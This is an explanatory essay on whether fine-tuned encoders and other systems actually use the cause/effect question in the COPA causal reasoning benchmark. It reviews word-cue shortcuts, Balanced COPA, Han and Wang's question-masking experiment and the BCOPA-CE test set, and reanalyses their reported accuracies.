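# Masking the question type in commonsense reasoning benchmarks: do models use the instruction?

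## The COPA benchmark and its two questions

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In some commonsense reasoning benchmarks, every item includes an instruction telling the model which relation to look for, such as the cause of an event or its effect. To mask the question type, an experimenter deletes this instruction or replaces it with a randomly chosen one, then checks whether the model's accuracy falls. If accuracy doesn't change, the model may be ignoring the instruction, the items may be easy to answer without it, or both.

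Much of this work concerns the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, or COPA, an English-language test of causal reasoning about everyday events that Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published in 2011. A COPA item consists of a premise (one sentence describing an event), a question, and two further sentences, the alternatives. The question asks either for the cause of the premise or for its effect, and this choice between cause and effect is the item's question type. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, gave one example of each:

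| | Effect item | Cause item |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The man lost his balance on the ladder. | The man fell unconscious. |
| Question | What happened as a result? | What was the cause of this? |
| Alternative 1 | He fell off the ladder. (right) | The assailant struck the man on the head. (right) |
| Alternative 2 | He climbed up the ladder. | The assailant took the man's wallet. |

All four alternatives describe things that could happen. The task is to pick the more plausible alternative for each question. People find this very easy, and Gordon and colleagues put human accuracy at 99%. Two raters disagreed on only 26 of the 1,000 items, and the developers replaced those with new items that both raters agreed on. They then randomly split the items into a development set and a test set of 500 each, and randomised the position of the right answer, so guessing scores 50% on average.

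*From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) describes how an author writes an item. The author thinks of two events, one of which clearly causes the other, and makes one the premise and the other the right alternative. The author then adds a third event, the wrong alternative, which has no clear causal relation to the premise. This last step is the hard one because the wrong alternative should still be related to the premise in meaning or time. Otherwise, a program could find the right answer just by checking which words tend to occur together.

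### How programs answer COPA items

The early systems did little more than check which words turn up together. They relied on pointwise mutual information, a statistic that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding both words within a set distance of each other, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each word at all. The system computes this for the words of the premise and each alternative, and picks the alternative with the stronger association. The best system that Gordon and colleagues compared drew its counts from 10.4 million personal stories on weblogs and scored 65.4%. As they describe the procedure, it applies the same calculation to cause and effect items, so it scores well above chance without using the question type.

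Gordon and colleagues found these scores discouraging and suspected that systems would need some form of automated reasoning on top of text statistics. The next large gains came from pretraining. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced *BERT*, a neural network that learns from ordinary text before it is trained on any particular task. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words on both sides. During pretraining, it learns to fill in blanked-out words and to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task, letting all the network's parameters change.

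To fine-tune an encoder on COPA, researchers turn each item into two pairs of sentences. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, spell out the procedure. For alternative i, the network receives the premise and that alternative together, with a special symbol in front. The vector that the network computes for this symbol, z_i, serves as a summary of the pair, and a final layer turns it into a single score:

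y_i = w · z_i + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, along with the rest of the network, to score the right pair above the wrong one. The model's answer is the alternative with the higher score.

The network rates each alternative separately against the premise, and the ratings are compared afterwards. It does not receive the word "cause" or "effect". Kavumba and colleagues encode the question type only in the order of the sentences. The premise comes first in an effect item and the alternative comes first in a cause item, so the cause always comes first in a correct pair. The correct pair for the ladder item is the lost balance followed by the fall, and for the other item it is the blow followed by the loss of consciousness. A network that ignored sentence order would be a question-blind model, one whose choice does not depend on the question type.

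Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) included COPA in *SuperGLUE*, a collection of eight difficult language tasks, using 400 of COPA's development items for training and 100 for development. Their fine-tuned BERT scored 70.6%, the best result they knew of from other researchers was 84.4%, and they estimated human performance at 100%. Kavumba and colleagues got 76.5% from BERT and 87.7% from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved pretraining that omits next-sentence prediction.

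Prompting a large language model, by contrast, leaves its parameters unchanged. The model receives the whole item as text and continues it. Roemmele and Gordon's prompt opens with four solved items, followed by the new item's premise, its question in words and its two numbered alternatives. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "The more plausible result is Alternative", which the model completes with a 1 or a 2. The question type therefore appears in both the question and the closing sentence of every item, and an experimenter who wants to hide it has to change both. With this prompt, Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 97.6% of the test set correctly, so by 2024 there was little room left for improvement in the overall COPA score.

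### Shortcuts and partial-input baselines

A high score does not show how the model arrived at its answers. The model may have used a shortcut, which is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) gives an example from a vision benchmark. Books are one of the objects in 64 of its questions about depth, and they are the closer object in 60 of those. A program that always answered "books" on these questions would be right 94% of the time without using the picture.

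Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" slightly differently, to mean a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. A shortcut in their sense is a property of the model, while a shortcut as defined above is a property of the data. The difference matters here because a dataset can contain a pattern that a given model never uses.

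To look for such patterns, researchers use partial-input baselines, which are models that get only part of each item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the steps in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The researcher chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. With large language models, the researcher can use a prompt instead of training. *BenchMarker* (2026) still detects shortcuts this way, by having three strong models answer multiple-choice items without the question and taking a majority vote.

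Many of the early baselines of this kind were for natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.

If a model does well on the hypotheses alone, they contain clues to some of the answers. Poor performance doesn't rule out other shortcuts, as Feng and colleagues showed by adding code words to an NLI dataset, one in each premise and one in each hypothesis. For example, the code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F, and neutral if it contained D. A model that sees only one of the two sentences can do no better than chance using the code words, but a model that sees both can score 100% by looking up the combination, whatever the sentences mean. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in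 *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that good performance on the hypotheses alone shows only that a model with the full input could be ignoring the premise.

### Word cues in COPA

Kavumba and colleagues applied this method to COPA. They removed the premise and trained RoBERTa on the two alternatives alone, which should have left its accuracy at 50%, but it averaged 59.6%. They traced the extra accuracy to common words that appear more often in correct alternatives than in wrong ones, or the reverse. In 106 of the 500 development items, the word "a" appears in exactly one alternative, and that alternative is correct 57.5% of the time. The word "was" appears in just one alternative in 55 items, and that alternative is correct 61.8% of the time. "The" appears in just one alternative in 85 items, but that alternative is correct only 38.8% of the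 time. No single word helps much (always choosing the alternative with "a" in those 106 items would gain about eight items over guessing), but a network can combine many of them.

Kavumba and colleagues then tested whether models trained on complete items also used these cues. They divided the test set into 190 Easy items, which the model without premises had answered correctly in all three training runs, and the remaining 310 Hard items. With the full input, BERT scored 83.9% on the Easy items and 71.9% on the Hard ones, while RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%.

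A few items were probably labelled Easy by chance, since random guessing would get one item in eight right three times in a row. The Easy items might also be easier in themselves. The older word-association systems, which had no training on COPA, give mixed evidence on this. The weblog system did about equally well on both subsets (65.8% and 65.2%), while a stronger system from 2017 showed a gap of six points.

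Balanced COPA, which Kavumba and colleagues built as a remedy, is also a better test. It adds a mirrored item for each of the 500 development items, with the same alternatives and question type but a new premise that makes the other alternative right. For example, one original item asks why a stain came out of a shirt, and the answer is that the speaker bleached the shirt rather than patched it. In the mirrored item, the shirt no longer has a hole, so the answer is that the speaker patched it. Each alternative is right once and wrong once, so no word in the alternatives can predict which one is right. By majority vote, crowdworkers solved 97% of a sample from the balanced set, compared with 100% for the original.

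After training on Balanced COPA, BERT scored 74.7% on the Easy items and 74.4% on the Hard ones. The test items had not changed, so if the Hard ones were simply more difficult, the gap should have remained. Balanced COPA is twice the size of the original training set, which slightly complicates the comparison. With a balanced set of the original size, the gap only shrank from twelve points to four. Still, BERT had probably been relying on the cues. It could also do nearly as well without them, since its overall score fell only from 76.5% to 74.5%.

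Kavumba and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa, unlike BERT, does not appear to rely on the cues, but their figures seem to me less clear-cut.

RoBERTa's six-point gap also closed after training on the full balanced set (88.9% and 89.0%), as one would expect if the model had been using them to some extent.

Balanced COPA stops a model from succeeding without the premise, but not without the question, because each twin keeps the question type of its original. Both shirt items ask for a cause, and the wrong alternative would not be a sensible effect in either of them.

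The rule for writing COPA items makes this common. If only one alternative has a clear causal relation to the premise, a reader can find it without seeing the question. *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, Gordon's web page for the benchmark, gives the example of a tipped bottle whose liquid either pours out or freezes. The answer is clear without knowing that the question asks for a result. Some items do depend on the question. In one test item, a girl loses control of her bike, and the alternatives are that she let go of the handlebars and that she crashed into a fence. Letting go is a likely cause and the crash a likely effect, so the answer depends on the question type, which here is effect. But on items like the bottle example, a model can be right without using the words "cause" or "effect", or the sentence order that replaces them.

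## Masking the question type in COPA: the 2021 experiment

In *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, Han and Wang (2021) tested whether fine-tuned models answered COPA items without using the question type. They suspected that the models picked the alternative closest in meaning to the premise. The cause and the effect of an event usually share its subject matter, so closeness in meaning can help a model find a related event but not determine which of the two came first.

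Han and Wang illustrate the problem with an item from COPA's development set. A woman banishes some children from her property, and the question asks for the cause. The right alternative is that the children trampled through her garden. BERT chose the other alternative, that they hit a ball into her yard, which Han and Wang label as an effect. They write that BERT is more likely to fail on items like this, where the wrong alternative answers the opposite question, but they don't say by how much.

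### How the masking worked

Han and Wang fine-tuned four encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, and DeBERTa. They trained each model on 90% of COPA's 500 development items, used the other 10% to decide when to stop training, and then tested it on the 500 test items. They repeated this with 20 random seeds per model and averaged the results, excluding runs in which the model answered 80% or fewer of its own training items correctly.

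The models received the question type only through sentence order, with the supposed cause first, as in Kavumba and colleagues' *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*. This instruction can't be deleted, because the two sentences have to come in some order. Han and Wang therefore left the training unchanged and masked the instruction by choosing the order at random for each test item. About half the items kept their true question, and the rest got the flipped question, with "cause" exchanged for "effect" or the reverse.

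One of the test items has the premise "The accident was my fault" and asks for the effect. The alternatives are "I felt guilty", which is right, and "I pressed charges". Depending on the random choice, the model gets the two pairs of sentences in either the first or the second row of this table:

| Order | Pair with alternative 1 | Pair with alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True question (effect) | The accident was my fault. I felt guilty. | The accident was my fault. I pressed charges. |
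| Flipped question (cause) | I felt guilty. The accident was my fault. | I pressed charges. The accident was my fault. |

In both rows, the model gets a point for choosing "I felt guilty", the original answer, which is correct under the true question type. In the second row, the question becomes why the accident was the speaker's fault, and neither alternative explains that. Han and Wang hold that items with a flipped question have no correct answer, so a model that used the question should have no reason to prefer the original answer. A model that ignored the question would choose "I felt guilty" in both rows and score as well as before.

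For comparison, they also tested an older system that uses the question type by construction. Sasaki, Takase and colleagues, in *Handling Multiword Expressions in Causality Estimation*, built it in 2017 from statistics on 700 million web documents. Their program searches the documents for sentences that fit templates such as "B because A" and records which words appear in the cause slot and which in the effect slot. From these counts it computes the causal strength of word i as a cause of word j:

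CS(i, j) = [ p(i, j) / (p(i)^α · p(j)) ]^λ · [ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)^α) ]^(1−λ)

p(i, j) is the probability of finding i in the cause slot and j in the effect slot of the same sentence, p(i) is the probability of finding i as a cause, and p(j) is the probability of finding j as an effect. The first bracket measures how much the effect depends on the cause, and the second measures how sufficient the cause is to produce the effect. The exponent α, which Sasaki and colleagues set to 0.66, keeps rare words from scoring too high, and λ sets the balance between the brackets. The score for two sentences is the average score of all pairs of content words, with one word from each sentence. The program treats phrases such as "shut off" as single words, so it can link "bedtime" strongly to shutting off a television.

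The system treats the premise as the cause and each alternative as a possible effect for an effect item, and reverses these roles for a cause item. Flipping the question therefore makes it look up different numbers, such as how often "guilty" appears as a cause of "fault" instead of how often "fault" appears as a cause of "guilty".

### Accuracy with and without the question

The first two columns of numbers below are Han and Wang's published accuracies, in per cent. The other three are calculated from those two.

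| System | True question (A) | Masked (M) | Ideal masked score (25 + A/2) | Flipped question (B = 2M − A) | Share of expected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 69.0 | 59.8 | 68.5 | 5% |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 19% |
| ALBERT | 88.0 | 80.2 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 41% |
| DeBERTa | 91.6 | 87.8 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 18% |
| Corpus statistics | 70.8 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 51.4 | 93% |

When the question was hidden, BERT's score fell by half a point, which is two or three items out of 500. RoBERTa and DeBERTa each fell by less than four points, ALBERT by almost eight, and the corpus-statistics system by almost ten. Han and Wang conclude that the four encoders seem not to use the question type, while the corpus-statistics system does. They qualify this by adding that the encoders "do not completely ignore the question type", since their scores do fall.

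The masked scores make the effect look smaller than it is, because about half the masked items still have their true question. On those items, a model should be about as accurate as before. If B is the rate at which it chooses the original answer under a flipped question, then

M = A/2 + B/2, and so B = 2M − A.

For DeBERTa, B is 2 × 87.8 − 91.6 = 84.0. Its accuracy falls by 7.6 points when the question is the wrong one, but averaging over all the items halves the drop to 3.8 points.

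Han and Wang allow for this in their target. They write that a perfectly robust model should score half its original accuracy plus half of chance level, or 25 + A/2, where A is the original accuracy in percent. For DeBERTa, the target is 70.8%, which is still far above 50%. Its masked score of 87.8% should therefore be compared with the range from 70.8% to its original accuracy of 91.6%.

The last column of the table gives the actual drop as a share of the expected drop, (A − B)/(A − 50). This share ranges from 5% for BERT to 93% for the corpus-statistics system. Another way to express these results is the retained share, which is the percentage of above-chance accuracy that remains after a change to the input. DeBERTa's retained share is 91% based on the masked score and 82% based on the estimate for flipped questions.

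The estimates of B are rough because Han and Wang don't report how many items were flipped, or whether they drew a new random order for every run. If the order decides whether a model is right on 100 of the 500 items, a single random draw would give the masked score a standard deviation of about one point, and B a standard deviation of about two. BERT's loss could easily be noise, but ALBERT's estimated fall of 15.6 points is too large to be noise. The corpus-statistics system has no random seeds to average over, so its 51.4% could be off by a few points, though it would still be close to chance.

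That system is a useful check on the method because its drop shows that the masked test can detect a system that depends on the direction of the question. It is less convincing as a standard for the other systems. Han and Wang count a lower masked score as better, but the corpus-statistics system answers only 70.8% of ordinary items correctly, compared with 91.6% for DeBERTa. It may fall to chance because its counts contain little information about which events belong together once the direction is wrong. If its counts contained more information about related events, its score under flipped questions would rise and it would look worse by this measure.

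### Reliance on similarity

Han and Wang tried to support the idea that the encoders rely on similarity by using an existing BERT-based program that rates how close two texts are in meaning. The program scored 66.8% when it chose the alternative closer to the premise, and the fine-tuned BERT scored only slightly higher, at 69.5%. They take this as a sign that BERT depends too much on similarity.

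The score shows that similarity is a strong shortcut in COPA. It is weaker evidence about BERT, because two systems can have similar scores and give different answers. With accuracies of 66.8% and 69.5%, they could agree on anywhere from 36% to 97% of the items. A count of the items both got wrong would have been better evidence.

The other experiment gives more direct evidence. Han and Wang added the premise itself as a third choice to every test item. This choice is always wrong, because an event can't be its own cause or effect, but it is as similar to the premise as a choice can be. Any third choice makes an item somewhat harder, so for comparison they also ran a version whose third choice was a wrong alternative picked at random from the test set.

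| System | Two alternatives | Plus a random sentence | Plus the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 59.3 | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| ALBERT | 88.0 | 86.7 | 71.9 |
| DeBERTa | 91.6 | 90.8 | 77.9 |
| Corpus statistics | 70.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |

An encoder scores each choice separately, so adding the premise as a third choice doesn't change the first two scores. A right answer can become wrong only if the premise outscores it. BERT's accuracy fell by 57.9 points, so the premise outscored the right alternative in 83% of the items that BERT had previously answered correctly. The same calculation gives 23% for RoBERTa, 18% for ALBERT and 15% for DeBERTa. Adding the premise barely affected the corpus-statistics system, presumably because people seldom write that an event caused itself.

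BERT evidently gives very high scores to sentences that resemble the premise. But no training item paired a sentence with itself, so the models may treat an exact repetition in ways that do not carry over to ordinary COPA items. BERT's 11.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often similarity decides its answers on those items.

This experiment also measures whether a model rejects repeated sentences, which is separate from whether it uses the question. A model could favor repeated sentences and still distinguish causes from effects, or reject them and ignore the question. The encoders rank differently on the two measures, because DeBERTa was best at rejecting the repeated premise but ALBERT's answers depended most on sentence order.

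### From flat accuracy to an ignored question

Han and Wang reason that if a model performs just as well without the question type, its predictions do not depend on the question type. This inference needs several assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

Accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, because it records only the balance between gains and losses. BERT gave the original answer on 69.5% of items under the true question and on roughly 68.5% under the flipped one. It could have done this by changing its answer on only 1% of the items, or by losing the original answer on 31.5% of them and gaining it on another 30.5%, which would mean different answers on 62% of the test. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but moderate switching in both directions is quite possible, especially for a model that gets nearly a third of the items wrong under the true question. For DeBERTa,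 the possible range is narrower, from about 8% to 24%. The experimenters could have measured the switching directly by giving the model every item in both orders and counting the changed answers.

The encoders in this experiment never saw COPA's worded question, so it is also an assumption that they had an instruction to ignore. They had to learn from a few hundred training items that the first sentence stood for the cause and the second for the effect. The order is much looser in ordinary English. "The man broke his toe. He dropped a hammer on his foot", from an item on Gordon's web page, is natural with the effect first.

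BERT's pretraining had also prepared it poorly for using sentence order. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared two pretraining tasks that use pairs of passages. In BERT's task, the model judges whether the second passage followed the first or came from a different document. In the new task, both passages are consecutive parts of one document, and the model judges whether they are in the right order or swapped. At telling the right order from the swapped one, a small model pretrained with BERT's task scored 52.0%, about the same as guessing, while one pretrained with the new task scored 86.5%. Lan and colleagues conclude that BERT's task mainly teaches a model to notice changes of topic, since passages from different documents are usually about different things.

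ALBERT, the model they built with the new task, also lost the most under masking. Its pretraining may be the reason, but Han and Wang did not test this, and the four encoders differ in many other ways. RoBERTa's pretraining includes neither task, yet it lost more than BERT. If the explanation is right, masking partly measured how well each encoder could recognize sentence order, which is a different skill from understanding the words "cause" and "effect".

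Other researchers have stated the causal direction in words. Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2021), in *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning by Adversarial Training and Data Augmentation*, joined the two sentences with "because" and put the supposed effect first. For the accident item, their model would compare "I felt guilty because the accident was my fault" with "I pressed charges because the accident was my fault". *Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification* (2021) describes models that received "It is because" or "As a result" as a prompt. Swapping these prompts would come closer to testing whether a model uses a stated instruction.

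However, the word "because" made little difference to ordinary accuracy. RoBERTa averaged 86.2% in the experiments by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, and Han and Wang got 86.3% from sentence order alone. The two teams trained somewhat differently, so the comparison is loose, but similar scores are what one would expect if few COPA items depend on the direction.

### Why 50% may be the wrong target

My main doubt is whether a good model should choose the original answer only half the time when the question is flipped. Han and Wang expect this because they think neither alternative is then correct. But the task in COPA is to choose the *more* plausible alternative, and one wrong answer can be more plausible than the other.

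Roemmele and Gordon describe a writing rule under which only the right alternative has a clear causal relation to the premise. That relation remains when the question changes, but it runs in the wrong direction. In one test item, a man takes sleeping medication, and the alternatives are that he became drowsy or that he ran a fever. The original question asks for the effect. If it asked for the cause instead, a reader might object that the medication produces drowsiness. Forced to choose, the same reader might still pick drowsiness, reasoning that the questioner had probably mixed up cause and effect, or that a man who was already drowsy might have decided to go to bed.

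This reader noticed the question, found that nothing fitted it well, and fell back on the related event. A defender of the 50% target could reply that this is just what Han and Wang object to, choosing an event because it is related and overlooking the direction. That fairly describes the answer, but the reader reached it after considering the question, which a question-blind model would not do. Both would give the original answer, so the masked score doesn't distinguish them.

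In some items, the original answer fits both the original question and the flipped one. In one test item, a teenager snuck out of the house, and the question is why. The right answer is that his parents grounded him, which is also a very likely result of sneaking out. In another, a raccoon ransacks a garbage can because the lid was off, but a raccoon also tends to leave the lid off afterward. Even someone who reads the flipped question carefully should keep the original answer in both cases.

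On other items, flipping the question should change the reader's answer. One says that the rain was pouring down and asks whether the effect was that the storm worsened or that the speaker dashed to get inside. If the question asks for the cause instead, the worsening storm is clearly the better answer. The item about the banished children also belongs here if one accepts Han and Wang's label for the ball, although hitting a ball into someone's yard could also be a reason for being banished. On items like these, a careful reader would choose the original answer much less than half the time, and one who always switched would get no credit under the flipped question.

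The proper target therefore depends on the mixture of items. Suppose that a reader who makes no mistakes on ordinary COPA keeps the original answer on a share k of the flipped items, switches on a share s, and guesses on the rest. The reader would then give the original answer at the rate

B = k + (1 − k − s)/2 = 1/2 + (k − s)/2.

This is 50% only if k equals s, meaning that the original answer remains the better one exactly as often as the other becomes better. With hypothetical values of 70% for k and 10% for s, B would be 80% and the masked score 90%, even though this reader paid attention to every question. Han and Wang's formula would set the same reader a target of 75%. The rule for writing wrong alternatives suggests that k is larger than s in COPA, but not by how much.

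People could settle this by answering the flipped items. Han and Wang collected human answers on ordinary COPA items, where the majority vote of three people was right 98.0% of the time, but they report no human score under masking. DeBERTa chose the original answer on an estimated 84.0% of flipped items, which is hard to interpret without a human score. If people also chose it on about 84%, DeBERTa's result would give no reason to think it ignored the question, but if they chose it on 55%, the original criticism would largely hold.

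A drop is easier to interpret than no drop. ALBERT's rate of giving the original answer fell by about 15.6 percentage points when the question was flipped, so its answers must have depended on sentence order in at least that share of the test items. By the same reasoning, the minimum is about 7% for RoBERTa and 8% for DeBERTa. Some of this dependence on order could come from awkward wording instead of causal direction. In the flipped version of the medication item, for example, "He became drowsy" comes before the sentence that introduces the man.

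BERT is the model most likely to be ignoring the question type. Its score hardly changed when the question type was masked, it rated the bare premise above most right answers, and its pretraining gave it little practice in judging sentence order. However, the experiment does not show whether BERT failed to learn what the order meant or learned it but seldom needed it. COPA's training items do little to teach this convention, because a model can get most of them right by finding the event related to the premise.

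A better test would use items on which the two questions have different right answers, so that a model giving the same answer to both could not be right both times. Han and Wang built such a test set, BCOPA-CE, in which the answer choices are a cause and an effect of the same event, and each pair of choices appears with both questions.

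## Asking for both the cause and the effect: BCOPA-CE

A flipped COPA question often has no right answer, so Han and Wang wrote one for each of the 500 premises in COPA's test set. They kept the right alternative and replaced the wrong one with a new sentence that answers the opposite question, which is a cause if COPA asked for the effect and an effect if COPA asked for the cause. They then asked both questions about each premise with the same two alternatives, which gave 1,000 items.

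The item about the accident shows the change:

| | COPA | BCOPA-CE, effect | BCOPA-CE, cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | The accident was my fault. | The accident was my fault. | The accident was my fault. |
| Question | Effect | Effect | Cause |
| Alternative 1 | I felt guilty. (right) | I felt guilty. (right) | I felt guilty. |
| Alternative 2 | I pressed charges. | I was absent-minded. | I was absent-minded. (right) |

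In the COPA item, a reader who didn't see the question could still rule out "I pressed charges", because people rarely press charges over an accident they caused themselves. In BCOPA-CE, both alternatives fit the accident well, since absent-mindedness leads to it and guilt follows from it. The reader therefore has to know whether the question is about the cause or the effect.

BCOPA-CE keeps the premise and changes the question. Balanced COPA, the training set from *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, does the reverse. Each alternative is right once and wrong once in both sets, but only BCOPA-CE requires a model to use the question. Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote its new sentences, following similar rules about length and shared words.

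Han and Wang checked the result with nine people, in three groups of three. One group answered ordinary COPA items, another answered BCOPA-CE items with COPA's original question, and the third answered BCOPA-CE items with the opposite question. The groups' majority votes were right 98.0%, 99.0% and 100% of the time, respectively. People therefore found the new items no harder than the old ones, and the new sentences answer the questions they were written for.

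The perfect score is a little surprising, because some of COPA's original answers fit both questions. For example, being grounded could be either the cause or the effect of the teenager sneaking out, but it is marked wrong as the effect in BCOPA-CE. Perhaps the newly written effects were clearly better in such cases, or perhaps the check included few of them. Han and Wang don't give the number of items checked.

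### Why a question-blind model scores exactly 50%

Each premise comes with two alternatives, its cause and its effect. It appears in two items, one asking for the cause and the other for the effect. A question-blind model chooses the same alternative in both items, so it gets exactly one of them right. It therefore gets 500 of the 1,000 items right, or 50%.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses. The similarity program that scored 66.8% on COPA would score 50% here, because two sentences are equally close in meaning whichever question is asked. A model that always chose the shorter sentence would also score 50%. If a model chooses at random, picking C with probability c under either question, it gets c + (1 − c) = 1 item right per pair on average, so its expected score is 50%.

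Hector Levesque used the same idea in the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, illustrate it with two sentences about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large or too small. "It" means the trophy if the word is "large" and the suitcase if the word is "small". A model that ignores this word and picks the same noun both times gets one of the two sentences wrong. The challenge used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such a model's expected score is 50%. BCOPA-CE includes both questions, so a model without randomness that ignores the question type scores exactly 50%.

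*Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification* reports scores near 50% on BCOPA-CE for models that did not receive the question type, as the proof predicts.

A score of 50% does not prove that the model ignored the question. A model could answer both questions correctly for half the premises and both incorrectly for the other half. It would then score 50% even though its answer changed every time the question did.

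### What a score above 50% implies

Let p be the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly, r the share in which it gets both wrong, and u the share in which it gets exactly one right. These three shares add up to 1. A pair with one right answer contributes half as much to accuracy as a pair with two, so

accuracy = p + u/2.

Replacing u with 1 − p − r gives

accuracy = (1 + p − r)/2, and so p = 2 × accuracy − 1 + r.

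Since r can't be negative, p is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. It is at most the accuracy, because u can't be negative either. A model with 75% accuracy, for example, answers both questions correctly for between 50% and 75% of the pairs.

The first two columns of numbers below are Han and Wang's published accuracies, in per cent, and the last two are calculated from the BCOPA-CE score.

| Model | COPA | BCOPA-CE | Both right, at least | Both right, at most |
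|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 51.5 | 3.0 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 73.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 |
| ALBERT | 88.0 | 80.5 | 61.0 | 80.5 |
| DeBERTa | 91.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 | 72.3 |

The limits hold for each training run, so they also hold for these averages.

DeBERTa answered both questions correctly for at least 44.6% of the pairs, or about 223 of the 500 premises, and ALBERT did so for at least 61%. A model must change its answer to get both questions right, so the question must have affected the model's choice in all of those pairs. The stronger encoders therefore do not ignore the question type altogether.

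BERT's minimum is only 3%, or 15 pairs. This is more than a strictly question-blind model could achieve, but it is weak evidence that BERT understood the question. If swapping the sentences changed BERT's answers arbitrarily, BERT would get both questions right about as often as it got both wrong. An excess of 15 pairs is small enough that most of the changes could be arbitrary.

DeBERTa has the highest score on COPA, 3.6 points above ALBERT, but on BCOPA-CE it scores 8.2 points below ALBERT and slightly below RoBERTa. Choosing among the four models by COPA score would therefore have meant picking the wrong one for causal questions. Among the encoders, ALBERT's score also fell the most when Han and Wang masked the question type, so both experiments indicate that ALBERT depends on the question type most.

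### Using the question only where it matters

Masking the question lowered DeBERTa's COPA score by less than four points, which suggested that the question had little effect on its answers. By the estimate in the previous section, flipping the question on ordinary COPA items could have changed at most about 24% of DeBERTa's answers, 34% of RoBERTa's and 40% of ALBERT's. In BCOPA-CE, the models changed their answers on at least 44.6%, 46% and 61% of the pairs, respectively. The training was the same for both tests, so the difference must come from the items.

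A simple scoring rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives each alternative some points for how closely it is related to the premise, plus one more point if it stands in the right causal direction for the question. With invented numbers for the accident, the scores might be:

| Question | I felt guilty | I was absent-minded | I pressed charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4.5 | 2 |
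| Cause | 5 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 | 2 |

In the COPA item, the alternatives are guilt and pressing charges. Guilt scores higher under both the true question (6 to 2) and the flipped one (5 to 2), so masking the question does not change the answer. In BCOPA-CE, the alternatives are guilt and absent-mindedness. The model chooses guilt by 6 to 4.5 when asked for the effect, and absent-mindedness by 5.5 to 5 when asked for the cause. In both items, an alternative gets one extra point when it fits the question, but that point determines the answer only when the alternatives are about equally related to the premise.

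A model can therefore ignore the question type when the answer is clear without it and use it when the answer depends on it. COPA has many items of the first kind because of the writing rule that Roemmele and Gordon describe. When masking doesn't change accuracy on these items, we learn a good deal about the items but little about what the model would do on others.

The same rule also explains how a model can fail on BCOPA-CE without ignoring the question. If one alternative is more than a point ahead in relatedness, the model gives the same answer to both questions, even though it took the direction into account each time. A model might also correctly identify that the question asks for a cause but get the order of events wrong. So an unchanged answer in BCOPA-CE is definitely an error, but it doesn't show why the model made it.

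Han and Wang give one example of DeBERTa's errors. The premise is that a man's voice projected clearly throughout the auditorium, and the question asks for the cause. DeBERTa correctly chose "He spoke into the microphone" when the other alternative was "He greeted the audience". When the other alternative was "Everyone heard him", which is an effect, DeBERTa chose that instead.

To find out which words the model relied on when it answered the COPA item correctly, Han and Wang blanked out the words of "He spoke into the microphone" one at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in that answer changed. Blanking out "He" or "spoke" changed it most. Han and Wang argue that a person would rely on "microphone", because a microphone makes a voice carry, while "He" only refers back to the man. This is only one item, but the result is consistent with a model that first finds the related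 sentence and gives less weight to the causal link.

### Counting pairs as well as items

The microphone example doesn't show how DeBERTa answered when the question asked for the effect. If it chose "Everyone heard him" again, it gave the same answer to both questions. If it switched to the microphone, it used the question but confused cause with effect. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because getting both questions right in one pair and both wrong in another gives the same score as getting one right in each pair.

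For this reason, p should be reported next to accuracy. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) proves the same formula for a different kind of pair and shows how much the two measures can differ. Jiang and Zhai gave models a list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", asked whether one person stood in front of another, and then repeated the question with some statements reworded as "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73.1% but answered both versions correctly in 56.8% of the pairs.

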